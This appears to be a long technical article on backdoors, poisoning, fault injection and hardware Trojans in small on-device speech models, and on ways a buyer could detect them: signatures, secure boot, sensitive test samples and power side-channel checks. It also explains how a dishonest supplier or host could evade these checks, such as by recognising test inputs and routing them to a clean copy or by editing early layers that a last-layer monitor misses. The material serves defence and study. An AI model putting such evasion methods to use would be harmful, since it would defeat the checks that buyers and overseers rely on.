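Clements and Lao tested this on seven-layer networks for the digits and the ten-class photos. The triggers worked 95% to 100% of the time, and the altered networks gave the same answers as the originals on the test images. Making the digit network give any wrong answer for an ordinary-looking image meant altering an average of 0.03% of the 5,880 neurons in the fifth layer, or about two. Forcing a chosen answer took 0.39%, or about 23. The paper's abstract gives the 0.03% figure for forcing a chosen answer, but the detailed results contradict this.

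These experiments only simulated the attack in software. The attack is also poorly suited to an ordinary microcontroller, which runs the network as a program. The same multiplier does the work of many neurons, and the chipmaker usually doesn't know which model a customer will install. An attacker at the chipmaker would have to design a Trojan that recognises a popular model or reacts to something else. The risk is probably greater for a chip with a fixed network built into its circuits.

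Most methods for finding hardware Trojans compare a suspect chip with one known to be clean. Clements and Lao expect such comparisons to miss changes this small. A buyer could run the same model on another maker's chip and compare the answers, but they would differ only when an input triggers the Trojan.

### How the hoist maker could tell these attacks apart

None of these attacks would necessarily show up in the acceptance test. After an accident, a saved recording is more useful. Suppose an operator said "stop", the hoist classified it as "go", and an engineer feeds the exact recording into the model again:

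| Cause | Same recording on the same hoist | Same recording on a PC with the delivered model | Does the stored model match the delivered one? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor from faults during training | "go" | "go" | Yes |
| Backdoor from bits changed in flash | "go" | "stop" | No |
| LATCH backdoor, with the fault now gone | "stop" | "stop" | Yes |
| Hardware Trojan | "go" | "stop" | Yes |

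The PC has to reproduce the chip's integer arithmetic, or small rounding differences could also change the answer. A buyer with only a compiled library would need a second chip, preferably from another manufacturer, and a version of the library that runs on it.

The LATCH result looks exactly like a temporary fault in a clean model. Several unexplained failures that all end in "go" would be more suspicious but wouldn't prove a backdoor, since a fault can also make a clean network favour one answer.

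## Tests of whether a delivered model has been changed

An engineer can check whether the model in a hoist still matches the delivered file by comparing their hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical.

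### Hashes, signatures and secure boot

The hoist maker has to get the correct hash from a source it trusts. A model hub that swaps the file can also swap the hash shown beside it. The supplier can prevent this by signing the hash with its private key.

A hash depends on a file's exact bytes, so quantising a float model or converting it to C code changes the hash. If the supplier signs the float model and another company converts it, the supplier's signature doesn't cover the code on the chip. Whoever builds the final program has to sign it.

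Secure boot repeats the check every time the device starts. The chip first runs a small stored program that nobody can overwrite. It hashes the main program, checks the signature with a stored public key, and starts the main program only if the signature is valid. *Trusted Firmware-M Generic Threat Model*, which covers open-source security software for Arm microcontrollers, describes a design in which a bootloader called MCUboot does this.

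An old version of the program also has a valid signature. If the hoist maker found a backdoor and issued a clean model, someone with the device could reinstall the backdoored version, and it would pass the signature check. The same document therefore calls for a counter in protected hardware, which lets MCUboot reject outdated versions.

The signature also has to cover the model. Espressif's speech models have their own storage partition. If secure boot checked only the program on such a chip, a changed model would load normally.

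Checking a model once at startup takes little computation, although Huckelberry and colleagues write that limited computing power makes strong cryptography difficult on TinyML devices. Hashing takes very roughly 50 clock cycles per byte in software, so hashing the 52.5 KB keyword spotter would take about 40 milliseconds at 64 MHz. Checking an elliptic-curve signature would add 16 to 47 milliseconds, by the estimate given earlier. A startup check would miss faults that later damage the weights in working memory.

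A signature proves only that someone with the supplier's private key approved the file. A dishonest supplier can sign a backdoored model, and an honest supplier can unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned recordings. Secure boot then prevents anyone without the key from changing the model, even to remove the backdoor. If the supplier sells a finished module and keeps the key, the hoist maker can't install a clean replacement.

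### Test inputs that reveal changed weights

A buyer with a locked chip can't read the model to hash it. The device can report a hash itself, but if an attacker has replaced the software that does this, the new software can return the old hash. He, Zhang and Lee made the same point in *VerIDeep* (2018) about cloud companies that host a customer's model. They proposed checking the model with specially made inputs, called sensitive samples, and published a later version in 2019.

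For a small change in the weights, the change in a model's output is approximately

change in output ≈ Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ) Δwᵢ

Here Δwᵢ is the change in weight i, and ∂f/∂wᵢ is the slope, or how strongly the output f responds to that weight. The slopes depend on the model's input. Suppose the value entering a connection is 0.02 for an ordinary recording and 0.8 for a modified one. Changing the connection's weight by 0.1 then shifts the neuron's sum by 0.002 for the ordinary recording and 0.08 for the modified one.

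To make a sensitive sample, the owner slightly adjusts an ordinary input so that the model's output becomes highly sensitive to small changes in the weights. A small change to a weight that feeds a switched-off neuron doesn't affect the output, so the owner needs several samples that together switch on as many neurons as possible. The owner records the original model's outputs for these samples and later compares them with the deployed model's. He and colleagues report detecting more than 99% of changes with fewer than 10 queries.

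According to Paul and Zuzak, AID, published in 2021, uses inputs close to the boundary between two answers. Suppose a recording gives "go" a score of 50.1% and "no" a score of 49.9%. A small change in the weights can easily reverse the order and so change the winning word. The method would therefore suit a library that returns only that word.

Both methods need the original weights, because the program that makes the test inputs has to calculate how the model responds to small changes. In *VerIDeep*, the customer has these weights because it owns the model and sends it to the cloud. The hoist maker does not have them, so it has to ask the supplier to make the test inputs. The supplier may refuse, because inputs near a boundary reveal something about how the model works and could help a competitor copy it.

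A dishonest supplier asked to provide the tests could make the test inputs from the backdoored model and record that model's answers as correct. The delivered model would then pass every time.

(Paul and Zuzak also say that a user of sensitive samples must be able to see the numbers entering the model's last layer. The 2018 version of the method needs only the model's outputs.)

The test inputs have to reach the model exactly as the owner made them. Small adjustments to a recording probably wouldn't survive a loudspeaker, a noisy yard and the hoist's microphone, so the buyer of a finished hoist couldn't use this method. An int8 model's rounded scores may also mask very small changes.

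An attacker who recognises the test inputs can evade the test. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) tested five newer methods on image networks. They made 270 modified models, using retraining, backdoors, bit flips, quantisation and pruning. On average, the models' answers changed 6 to 42 percentage points more often on the test inputs than on ordinary images, depending on the method.

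That gap makes the test inputs useful, but it also makes them recognisable. If the gap is Δ, the best possible detector of test inputs has an accuracy of at least (1 + Δ)/2, with test and ordinary inputs weighted equally. For a gap of 42 percentage points, this minimum is about 71%.

The detectors that the researchers built did much better. When the researchers knew which method the owner was using, the detectors' average AUC was between 0.989 and 1.000. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen test input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on other methods did worse, and caught only 54% of the test inputs from one method, PublicCheck. A dishonest host could use such a detector to send suspicious queries to a clean copy of the model and everything else to the altered one.

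Hoque and colleagues studied cloud services, where the host has plenty of computing power. Their detectors each used 500 decision trees, which might not fit on a small chip. But an attacker who had watched the hoist maker run its test once could instead store a short checksum of each test input and look for exact matches. The clean copy of the keyword spotter would take another 52.5 KB.

### Measuring power instead of answers

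Paul and Zuzak's method, Michscan, needs no help from the seller because it measures the chip's power consumption. Transistors draw current when they switch, and how many switch depends on the data. Replacing the byte 00000000 with 01111111 changes seven bits, while replacing it with 00000001 changes one. A chip running a model with different weights therefore draws slightly different amounts of current at each moment, even when the model gives the same answer.

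One experiment compared a clean and a poisoned model by measuring the voltage across a 10-ohm resistor in the power supply of an STM32F303RC microcontroller, 96 million times a second. Noise made single recordings from the two models look the same. Averaging 150 recordings of each made the difference visible, but collecting that many for every check would be slow.

Before deployment, the buyer instead takes these steps:

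1. Choose one input and record the chip's power 500 times while the model processes it.
2. Look for a frequency that stands out in all the recordings. On this chip it was 225 kHz.
3. Filter out everything except a band within 1% of that frequency.
4. Pick one filtered recording at random as the reference trace.
5. Calculate how closely each of the other 499 matches it.

The measure in the last step is the Pearson correlation:

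r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of the two recordings at moment i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The correlation is 1 for recordings with the same shape and near 0 for unrelated ones. The 499 results show how much the correlation varies while the model stays the same.

To check the model later, the buyer sends in the same input five times and calculates five new correlations. The Mann-Whitney test then asks whether these tend to be higher or lower than the 499 old ones. It uses only their order:

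U = n₁n₂ + n₁(n₁ + 1)/2 − R₁

There are n₁ new values and n₂ old ones, and R₁ is the sum of the new values' ranks when all values are ranked from lowest to highest. If all five new values are lower than all the old ones, their ranks are 1 to 5, so R₁ is 15 and U is 2,495, its largest possible value. The test converts U into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. Michscan raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen threshold.

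### What Michscan detected

Paul and Zuzak tested a keyword spotter, a network that detects people in pictures, a ResNet20 for the ten-class photo set and a small digit reader. They made 100 altered versions of each network for each of three attacks:

- For the backdoor, they retrained the whole network after adding a trigger to 20% of the training data for one class.
- For poisoning, they retrained only the last layer on randomly labelled data.
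- For fault injection, they changed four weights in the last layer with the Bit-Flip Attack.

With five or ten recordings per check, Michscan detected every altered model and raised no false alarms. In a further test on the digit reader, it detected all 300 changes to a middle layer, including single-bit changes.

The researchers simulated the bit flips by altering the weights in software and loading the damaged model onto the chip as usual, without a laser or magnetic pulse. The result therefore suggests that Michscan can detect lasting changes to stored weights, but it doesn't show that the method can catch a fault that corrupts one output and disappears before the next check.

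The paper's introduction gives 1,600 test cases, but its results section gives 2,400 attacks and 800 clean cases, a total of 3,200. The 1,600 is probably four networks times four conditions times 100 trials, and the total is probably double that because the results count the checks with five recordings and those with ten separately.

There were only 400 checks of clean models for each number of recordings. No false alarms in 400 checks means the true rate is probably below about 0.75%, by the divide-3 rule used earlier. The experiment is too small to distinguish a rate of 0.75% from a rate of 10⁻⁵. If the hoist maker checked 500 hoists every day, the higher rate would produce almost four false alarms a day, while the lower rate would produce one every 200 days.

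### Do the p-values add up?

The paper gives the alarm threshold as both 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵ % (10⁻⁷). Whether five recordings can produce a p-value as low as either threshold depends on how the researchers calculated it.

The exact calculation counts the ways to choose which 5 of the 504 ranks belong to the new values. There are about 266 billion, all equally likely if nothing has changed. The two most extreme have the new values all at the bottom or all at the top, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 in 266 billion, or about 7.5 × 10⁻¹².

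A common shortcut treats U as normally distributed. With five new values, U has a mean of 1,247.5 and a standard deviation of about 324, so even the most extreme result is 3.85 standard deviations from the mean. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 10⁻⁴, and a program using the shortcut could never raise an alarm at either threshold.

| New recordings | Smallest exact p-value | Smallest p-value with the shortcut |
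| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.003 |
| 5 | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 7 × 10⁻²¹ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

Paul and Zuzak don't say which calculation they used, but only the exact one could give their result with five recordings.

The exact calculation doesn't explain their results with three recordings, however. This table shows how many of the 100 checks in each condition raised an alarm, worked out from the paper's counts of correct results:

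| Network | Clean model | Four changed weights | Poisoned last layer | Backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword spotter | 77 | 16 | 43 | 78 |
| Person detector | 48 | 27 | 52 | 61 |
| ResNet20, photos | 54 | 15 | 77 | 84 |
| Digit reader | 26 | 9 | 47 | 59 |

With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, 400 checks of clean models should produce about 0.004 false alarms, but they produced 205. For all four networks, the clean model raised more alarms than the models with four changed weights.

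Paul and Zuzak point out that the test needs at least five values to be statistically valid. A small sample should make the exact test miss more real changes, but the false alarm rate should stay below the threshold.

Neither a change in the chip's temperature nor the shortcut explains the false alarms with three recordings. If the chip had warmed up after the researchers made the reference recordings, so that even a clean model no longer matched them, five recordings would have revealed the difference more clearly and the false alarms would have increased. Instead, they fell to zero. The shortcut would never raise an alarm with three recordings.

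The published procedure therefore doesn't easily explain both sets of results. The researchers may have used a different rule for three recordings, or counted something other than alarms. The results with five recordings could still be correct, but another team should reproduce them before a buyer relies on them.

Paul and Zuzak also suggest that a lower p-value indicates a more serious change. This can hold only up to a point, because the test uses ranks. Once all five new values are below all 499 old ones, a bigger change can't lower the p-value further.

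### A backdoor that the last layer doesn't show

Paul and Zuzak recommend recording power only during the model's last layer to save time and memory. They argue that a change to the model can alter its answer only by affecting this layer. That is true when the trigger is present, but the buyer's fixed test input probably doesn't contain it.

An attacker could edit the weights of one neuron in an earlier layer so that it switches on only when the tone plays. If that neuron already has a strong connection to "go", the attacker doesn't need to change the last layer. On the buyer's test input, which has no tone, the neuron stays off, as it did before the edit. The last layer therefore receives the same numbers, multiplies them by the same weights and should use the same power. This is an inference from how the method works. The experiments didn't test it, because the researchers' backdoor changed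 weights throughout the network.

Recording every layer would be safer, because the chip still has to read the edited weights. But Michscan would then have to detect a few changed bytes in the layer where the chip reads them, without any larger effects in later layers.

### When the reference is already backdoored

The 500 reference recordings have to come from a clean model. Paul and Zuzak assume that a licensed model is clean immediately after purchase, and say buyers can ensure this through model signing and audit trails (records of who handled the model and when). Buyers can use these measures to check that nobody changed the model on its way from the supplier, but a dishonest supplier could put a valid signature on a model that was already compromised.

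A keyword spotter that arrives with the tone backdoor would therefore match its own reference and pass every later check. If the supplier then removed the backdoor in an update, Michscan would raise an alarm about the clean model. The hoist maker has to make new reference recordings after every legitimate update, so an attacker who controls the update service can deliver a backdoored model just before the hoist maker records it as the new reference.

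If the hoist maker bought the same version of the model through two distributors and compared the hashes, a difference might mean that one distributor had altered its copy. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor planted by the supplier, because both copies would contain it.

### AdvScan

In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) use power recordings to check inputs instead of weights. They look for adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that tend to activate unusual combinations of neurons and so change the power consumption.

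The buyer makes about 100 reference recordings of power use for each possible output, using a different ordinary input each time. When the model outputs "go", AdvScan compares the new recording with the reference for "go". An altered "stop" may be classified as "go" without producing the power pattern of a normal "go".

The researchers tested AdvScan on networks that classify spoken keywords, photos and digits, using two types of microcontroller, one of them the STM32F303RC. AdvScan gave the wrong result for 40 of 318,400 inputs. All 40 were altered inputs that it failed to detect, and 24 of those were speech commands.

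AdvScan needs only one recording per input. It uses this formula from the one-sample t-test:

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s/√n)

The numerator is the difference between the new recording's correlation and the average of the reference correlations, s is the standard deviation of the reference correlations, and n is a sample size. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵ and n = 100, the number of reference recordings, AdvScan would raise an alarm whenever the new value was more than about half a standard deviation from the average, and about 64% of ordinary inputs would fail. No ordinary input failed, so the researchers presumably used n = 1, which puts the limit at about 4.7 standard deviations.

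AdvScan might be more useful than Michscan against a dishonest supplier, because its reference comes from ordinary inputs, and a backdoored model should behave normally on those. When the tone plays, the model would answer "go" through an unusual combination of neurons, and the power recording might not match that of a normal "go". This is only a possibility, because Paul and Zuzak didn't test backdoor triggers. The hoist maker would also have to be sure that none of its reference recordings contained the trigger.

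The AdvScan evaluation included a simulated attacker who knew the alarm threshold and weakened the changes to an input until AdvScan accepted it. By that point, the model had returned to the right answer in all 500 attempts with each type of attack. The attacker didn't try to make inputs that imitate normal power consumption, which would be a harder test.

The claim that AdvScan can run on the microcontroller itself needs more evidence. The reported delay is 2.6 milliseconds, including 0.96 milliseconds for the model to process an input. Even at 72 MHz, that is only about 69,000 clock cycles, too few for a whole keyword spotter, which uses many of its 38,600 weights repeatedly. The 0.96 milliseconds probably covers a smaller network or a single layer.

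The on-chip version would also need a different filter, which the paper doesn't describe. AdvScan's filter keeps a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, which the researchers found with an external recorder taking 105 million samples a second. The STM32F303RC's own converter takes 5.14 million samples a second, so it can directly represent only frequencies up to 2.57 MHz.

AdvScan comes from the same two researchers as Michscan and doesn't repeat the tests with altered weights, so it isn't an independent replication.

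### Screening chips before assembly

A hoist maker could also check the microcontrollers it buys before installing any model on them. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) propose such a check as a step between a basic function test and an X-ray or destructive inspection. They tested an Atmel XMEGA chip running an encryption program, not a neural network.

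They trained a detector on 1,600 power recordings of the clean program. It then flagged 93.2% of the recordings from an altered program, with a threshold set for 1% false alarms. The paper describes this as 93.2% of tampered devices, but all the recordings came from one chip in one session. The researchers also tested each change to the program separately:

| Change to the program | Recordings flagged at 1% false alarms | AUC |
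| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra work when the input starts with a certain byte | 100% | 1.000 |
| Added delay | 99.8% | 0.9998 |
| One flipped bit in the encrypted output | 52.6% | 0.944 |
| Hidden command that returns a secret | 0% | 0.000 |

The detector missed the hidden command because nobody used it during the recordings. A power measurement covers only what the chip does during the test, so it would also miss a backdoor in a keyword spotter if the trigger was absent.

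The AUC of 0 in this last result means that the detector scored every recording with the hidden command as more normal than every clean recording. Thummala and colleagues call this "chance-level", but chance would give an AUC of about 0.5. The scores separated the two groups completely, but in the wrong direction, so something other than the hidden command's activity must have changed the power consumption, such as the code's position in memory or the chip's temperature. The same effect could have contributed to the other results, including the successful ones.

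### Temperature, ageing and differences between chips

Power consumption varies with temperature, the age of the parts and whatever else the chip is doing. Chips of the same type also differ slightly because of variations in manufacturing. Michscan therefore needs separate reference recordings for each device. A company with 500 hoists would have to make 250,000 recordings and repeat them after every update.

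Suppose the hoist maker recorded correlations between 0.87 and 0.93 for one hoist in a warm workshop. On a cold morning in the yard, all five new correlations are about 0.85. They rank below all 499 old values, so the exact p-value is about 10⁻¹¹. The hoist maker can be confident that something has changed, but can't tell from the p-value whether it was the model or the weather. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that Michscan can't identify the cause of an alarm. They list environmental changes and failing hardware among the possible causes.

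The p-value also depends on the recordings being independent. Paul and Zuzak argue that they are, because the model runs separately for each one. But five recordings made within a second share the same temperature and supply voltage. If those conditions are unusual, all five recordings will be unusual, but the calculation will count them as five separate pieces of evidence.

The hoist maker could make the reference recordings over several days and at different temperatures. This would reduce false alarms, but the reference correlations would also vary more, so a small change such as four altered weights would be harder to detect. Neither Michscan nor AdvScan includes results from a controlled range of temperatures or from chips that have aged.

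To deal with ageing, Paul and Zuzak suggest repeating AdvScan's reference recordings from time to time. Doing the same with Michscan would create a new risk, because if someone had changed the model since the last check, the new recordings would make the altered model the reference. The hoist maker should therefore check the model against the old recordings before replacing them.

If that check raises an alarm, an engineer who can read the chip's storage should compare the hash of the stored model with that of the delivered file. A mismatch means the stored model has changed. If the hashes match, the cause is more likely to be temperature, ageing or a failing part. If the chip is locked, the engineer needs the supplier's help to compare the hashes, but can still repeat the test once the hoist has returned to workshop temperature.

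## Field reports, expert ratings and suppliers' legal duties

As of October 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone backdooring, poisoning or deliberately causing faults in a TinyML model in a product on sale. Researchers carried out the known attacks.

Attackers have used software updates to spread ordinary malware. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes Operation ShadowHammer, in which attackers hid malicious code in an update tool from the computer maker ASUS. About half a million users received the update, but the attackers were targeting particular machines, which the code identified by their network hardware addresses. A backdoored model distributed through an update service could also be made to target particular devices.

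A recent flaw in a robot's update system is closer to the hoist maker's problem. The security company VicOne discusses it in *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks*. The flaw, CVE-2026-1442, exposed the keys that protect the robot's firmware packages. An attacker could use them to build an update that contained a backdoored model and still passed the robot's integrity checks. VicOne also describes an attack on a logistics company's fleet, but it is hypothetical, and the backdoor research the article cites concerns models far too large for a microcontroller.

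### Malicious files on model hubs

Malicious files on hubs such as Hugging Face are well documented, but "backdoor" often has a different meaning there, such as a hidden way into the computer of whoever loads the file, while the model itself gives normal answers.

Many of these attacks rely on pickle, a Python file format that some AI tools use to save models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and one of them can make Python call any function, including one that runs system commands. The attacker uploads a model with such an instruction inside, and the hub's scanner misses it. When an engineer loads the model, the command runs and connects the computer to the attacker's server. (The code sample printed in the ACM article wouldn't do this. It stores a destructive command as plain text, and loading the file only returns the text.)

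A TensorFlow Lite file, the usual format for microcontrollers, lists the weights and the operations to apply to them, and the device runs only operations that its own program already contains. Unlike a pickle file, it therefore doesn't run code of its own when loaded, although a deliberately malformed file could exploit a bug in the program that reads it.

C files and compiled libraries are code, so a supplier who delivers the keyword spotter as a library can include any instructions. On a simple microcontroller, these may have access to everything the hoist's own program can reach. An engineer can read C source but has to reverse-engineer a compiled library to see what it does.

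A pickle file could still harm the hoist maker through an engineer's PC. An open project may include the float model in this format, which can run code when opened, and the same PC may also quantise, compile and sign the hoist's software. An attacker who took over that PC could install a malicious converter or swap the int8 file before anyone signed it. The ACM article recommends formats such as safetensors, which store the weights without executable code, and opening models in an isolated environment. That environment shouldn't hold the signing key.

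### Models inside phone apps

Phone apps provide the best evidence of how easily someone could alter a model after its release, because researchers can download thousands of them from one store. Wei and colleagues knew of only one earlier backdoor attack on models from real apps, DeepPayload, which dates from 2021. The researchers who developed it collected 43,507 Android apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained a TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite model. They ran an automatic attack on all 116:

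| Result | Apps |
| --- | --- |
| App still worked with the backdoored model | 54 |
| App refused to run after repackaging | 34 |
| Attack program couldn't read the model | 18 |
| Model didn't take colour images as input | 8 |
| Model used an unsupported number format | 2 |

The attack worked on 54 apps, or 46.6%. These included payment and banking apps, but also demonstrations with few users. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, flagged none of them. Where the attack failed, only the checks against repackaging were a real defence, and the researchers expected to solve the other problems with more programming. Solving them all would have raised the total to 82 apps, or 71%.

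DeepPayload adds a small network to detect the trigger and a switch that replaces the model's output when the trigger appears. The original weights stay the same, so the attacker doesn't need to retrain the model. On five image networks, two of them designed for mobile devices, the addition reduced accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points and increased running time by at most 3.1%.

The added network would be harder to hide in a TinyML model. Its 30,625 parameters would take up about 31 KB as 8-bit integers. That is a small addition to a phone model with millions of parameters, but the keyword spotter's file would grow from 52.5 KB to more than 83 KB. A hoist maker that knew the expected size would notice. But a network that only had to recognise a steady tone could probably be much smaller.

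The newer attack by Wei and colleagues keeps the network's structure, so it wouldn't change the size in this way. They report an average attack success rate 12.5% higher than DeepPayload's on models from real apps. Their count of 89 extracted models doesn't show what share of apps someone could alter.

Other studies measure how easily someone can copy a model. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering neural networks from compiled programs, cites a survey by Sun and colleagues in which 41% of machine-learning apps didn't protect their models. Researchers could still extract models from 66% of the protected apps. Together, these figures suggest that models could be extracted from about 80% of the apps (41% plus 66% of the remaining 59%). An attacker who can read a model can prepare a backdoored version, but still has to get it onto someone's device.

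No comparable count seems to exist for models in microcontroller firmware. To make one, a researcher would have to buy each product, open it and read the chip's memory. Huckelberry and colleagues describe work by Vasile and colleagues, who extracted memory from three Amazon products and from devices made by Google, LG, Samsung and Asus. Such access is therefore sometimes possible, but that work was not about neural networks. TensorFlow Lite files carry a short identifying code near the beginning, so a program could search the extracted data for them, but it would miss models that a converter had turned into ordinary C code.

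### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

A backdoor in a hoist would become public only after several unlikely steps. Suppose 100 products contain one, and each has a 1 in 10 chance that a user reports a strange failure, a 1 in 20 chance that the maker then examines the model instead of blaming noise, and a 1 in 10 chance that an engineer then recognises the backdoor and publishes the finding. The chance of a public report is 1 in 2,000 per product, so there is about a 95% chance that none of the 100 backdoors is reported publicly.

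These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little we can learn from the public record. If nobody had planted any backdoors, the chance of no report would be 100%, barely higher than the 95% in this example.

Makers also have good reasons to lock their chips. Huckelberry and colleagues recommend read protection, which stops anyone from copying the firmware through the debugging port. It also keeps out buyers and independent researchers who want to inspect the model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers on models that run on phones and other devices. About half of the proposed defences protect the owner's intellectual property, although only about a quarter of the attack papers address this problem. Much of this research therefore aims to keep people out of the model, which doesn't help a buyer who needs to inspect it.

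Huckelberry and colleagues counted only 9 papers on TinyML security up to 2023, so few people were in a position to discover a real case.

The lack of reports suggests that large, clumsy attacks are rare, since somebody would probably investigate if thousands of doorbells stopped recognising visitors on the same day. Real attacks may also be rare because criminals have easier options, such as stealing passwords. But there is little evidence either way about quiet attacks on a few devices, and backdoors are well suited to those.

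### What the severity scores measure

Huckelberry and colleagues rated the attacks with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard 10-point scale for the severity of security flaws. They gave backdoors 4.2 and fault injection 5.7, both in the "medium" range of 4.0 to 6.9.

These scores come from a formula, and the researchers chose the inputs. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* gives the formula. (FIRST is an international association of security teams that maintains the system.) For a flaw that affects only the device containing it:

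impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a total loss and 0 for none. AV ranges from 0.2 if the attacker needs physical access to 0.85 if they can attack over a network. AC is 0.44 for a complex attack and 0.77 for a simple one. PR is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account on the device, and UI is 0.85 if they need no help from its user.

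For a backdoor, Huckelberry and colleagues assumed a complex attack that requires physical access and affects only integrity. These assumptions give an impact score of 3.60 (6.42 × 0.56) and an exploitability score of 0.52 (8.22 × 0.2 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85). Their sum, 4.12, is rounded up to 4.2.

A supplier who plants a backdoor before the sale never has to touch the device. With network access in the formula and everything else unchanged, exploitability rises to 2.22 and the score to 5.9. The table also shows what happens if the backdoor can make the hoist unusable, which counts as a loss of availability:

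| Attack | Access | Losses | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor, as rated in the survey | Physical | Integrity | 4.2 |
| Backdoor | Physical | Integrity and availability | 5.7 |
| Backdoor | Network | Integrity | 5.9 |
| Backdoor | Network | Integrity and availability | 7.4 |
| Fault injection, as rated in the survey | Physical | Integrity and availability | 5.7 |

The survey's higher score for fault injection comes entirely from the assumed loss of availability. CVSS measures severity, not probability, so the higher score doesn't mean that faults are more likely than backdoors.

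Network access isn't a perfect description of a supplier's attack either. The supplier can plant the backdoor from another country, but someone may have to stand near the hoist to play the tone. If the trigger is rain, nobody has to be there. CVSS has only one access input, so it can't describe planting and triggering separately. Huckelberry and colleagues gave malicious model updates a score of 7.5, assuming access from a nearby network and a total loss of all three properties. For a buyer worried about the supply chain, that may be a better guide than 4.2. (Another score in the survey doesn't match its inputs. An attack that intercepts the device's communications gets 7.5, but the formula gives 6.8.)

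Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested the formula in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*. They asked 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS to compare 66 types of flaw that covered 90% of the flaws in the US national database. They then looked for the set of scores closest to the official ones that fully agreed with the experts' combined judgement. The two sets differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. The gap between 4.2 and 5.9 is much larger, so the assumed access affects the score more than imprecision in the formula does.

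That test can't show whether the inputs suit neural networks. The base score also doesn't reflect where the device is or how many there are, so a backdoor gets the same score in one lamp as in 500 hoists unless the rater adjusts it with CVSS's optional environmental inputs.

*Model Manipulation*, by the research organisation RAND, rates the difficulty of altering, replacing or stealing a trained model as "moderate" and the consequences as "high". According to RAND, open model repositories and weak checks on where models come from have made such attacks easier. Huckelberry and colleagues rated the complexity of backdoors as high, but they were considering physical attacks on microcontrollers. RAND's category covers all kinds of machine learning and includes insiders and compromised suppliers. RAND also counts the loss of intellectual property among the consequences, which matters more to a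 model's owner than to the hoist maker.

Both ratings are judgements by a small number of people, and neither is based on data from real attacks. There doesn't seem to be a survey of whether TinyML engineers have found a tampered model or ever looked for one.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. A hoist that receives updates or works with a phone app would normally fall under it, while one with only a microphone and a switch might not.

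Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, which here means the hoist maker. Article 13 requires manufacturers to take due care that third-party components don't compromise the product's security. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. These duties apply from 11 December 2027. A supplier that sells its keyword spotter separately as software can also count as a manufacturer, with its own duty to handle vulnerabilities. A compiled library seems to count as software, but it is less clear whether a bare file of weights does.

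The reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026, and they include products already on the market. If the hoist maker learns that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its hoists, it must send the authorities:

- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available

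A severe security incident has the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, so a hoist maker that attributes every wrong answer to noise will have nothing to report. Reports go to the authorities rather than a public register, so a real case might stay out of public view for some time.

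The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, deals with poisoning and backdoors more directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act leaves the choice of adequate tests to providers and technical standards.

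Article 25 is more useful to a buyer because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. A hoist maker covered by this rule could ask for training records, test results or access to the weights. Components under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt, and the article doesn't give every buyer of a model a right to inspect the model's internals.

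The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products under certain EU safety laws. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A buyer in late 2026 therefore can't yet rely on Article 15 or Article 25. Many TinyML products, such as snore detectors and voice-controlled lamps, will probably never count as high-risk. Whether a model in a hoist does depends on whether it has a safety function and on the EU's separate machinery rules.

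Until then, the contract matters more. In it, the hoist maker can ask the supplier to name its data sources and subcontractors, supply a signed hash of the int8 file, let an independent laboratory inspect the weights, and report any suspected tampering within 24 hours. The 24-hour report would help the hoist maker meet its own deadline.

### Component lists for models

The Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The list must cover at least the components that the product uses directly. Manufacturers don't have to publish it or give it to buyers.

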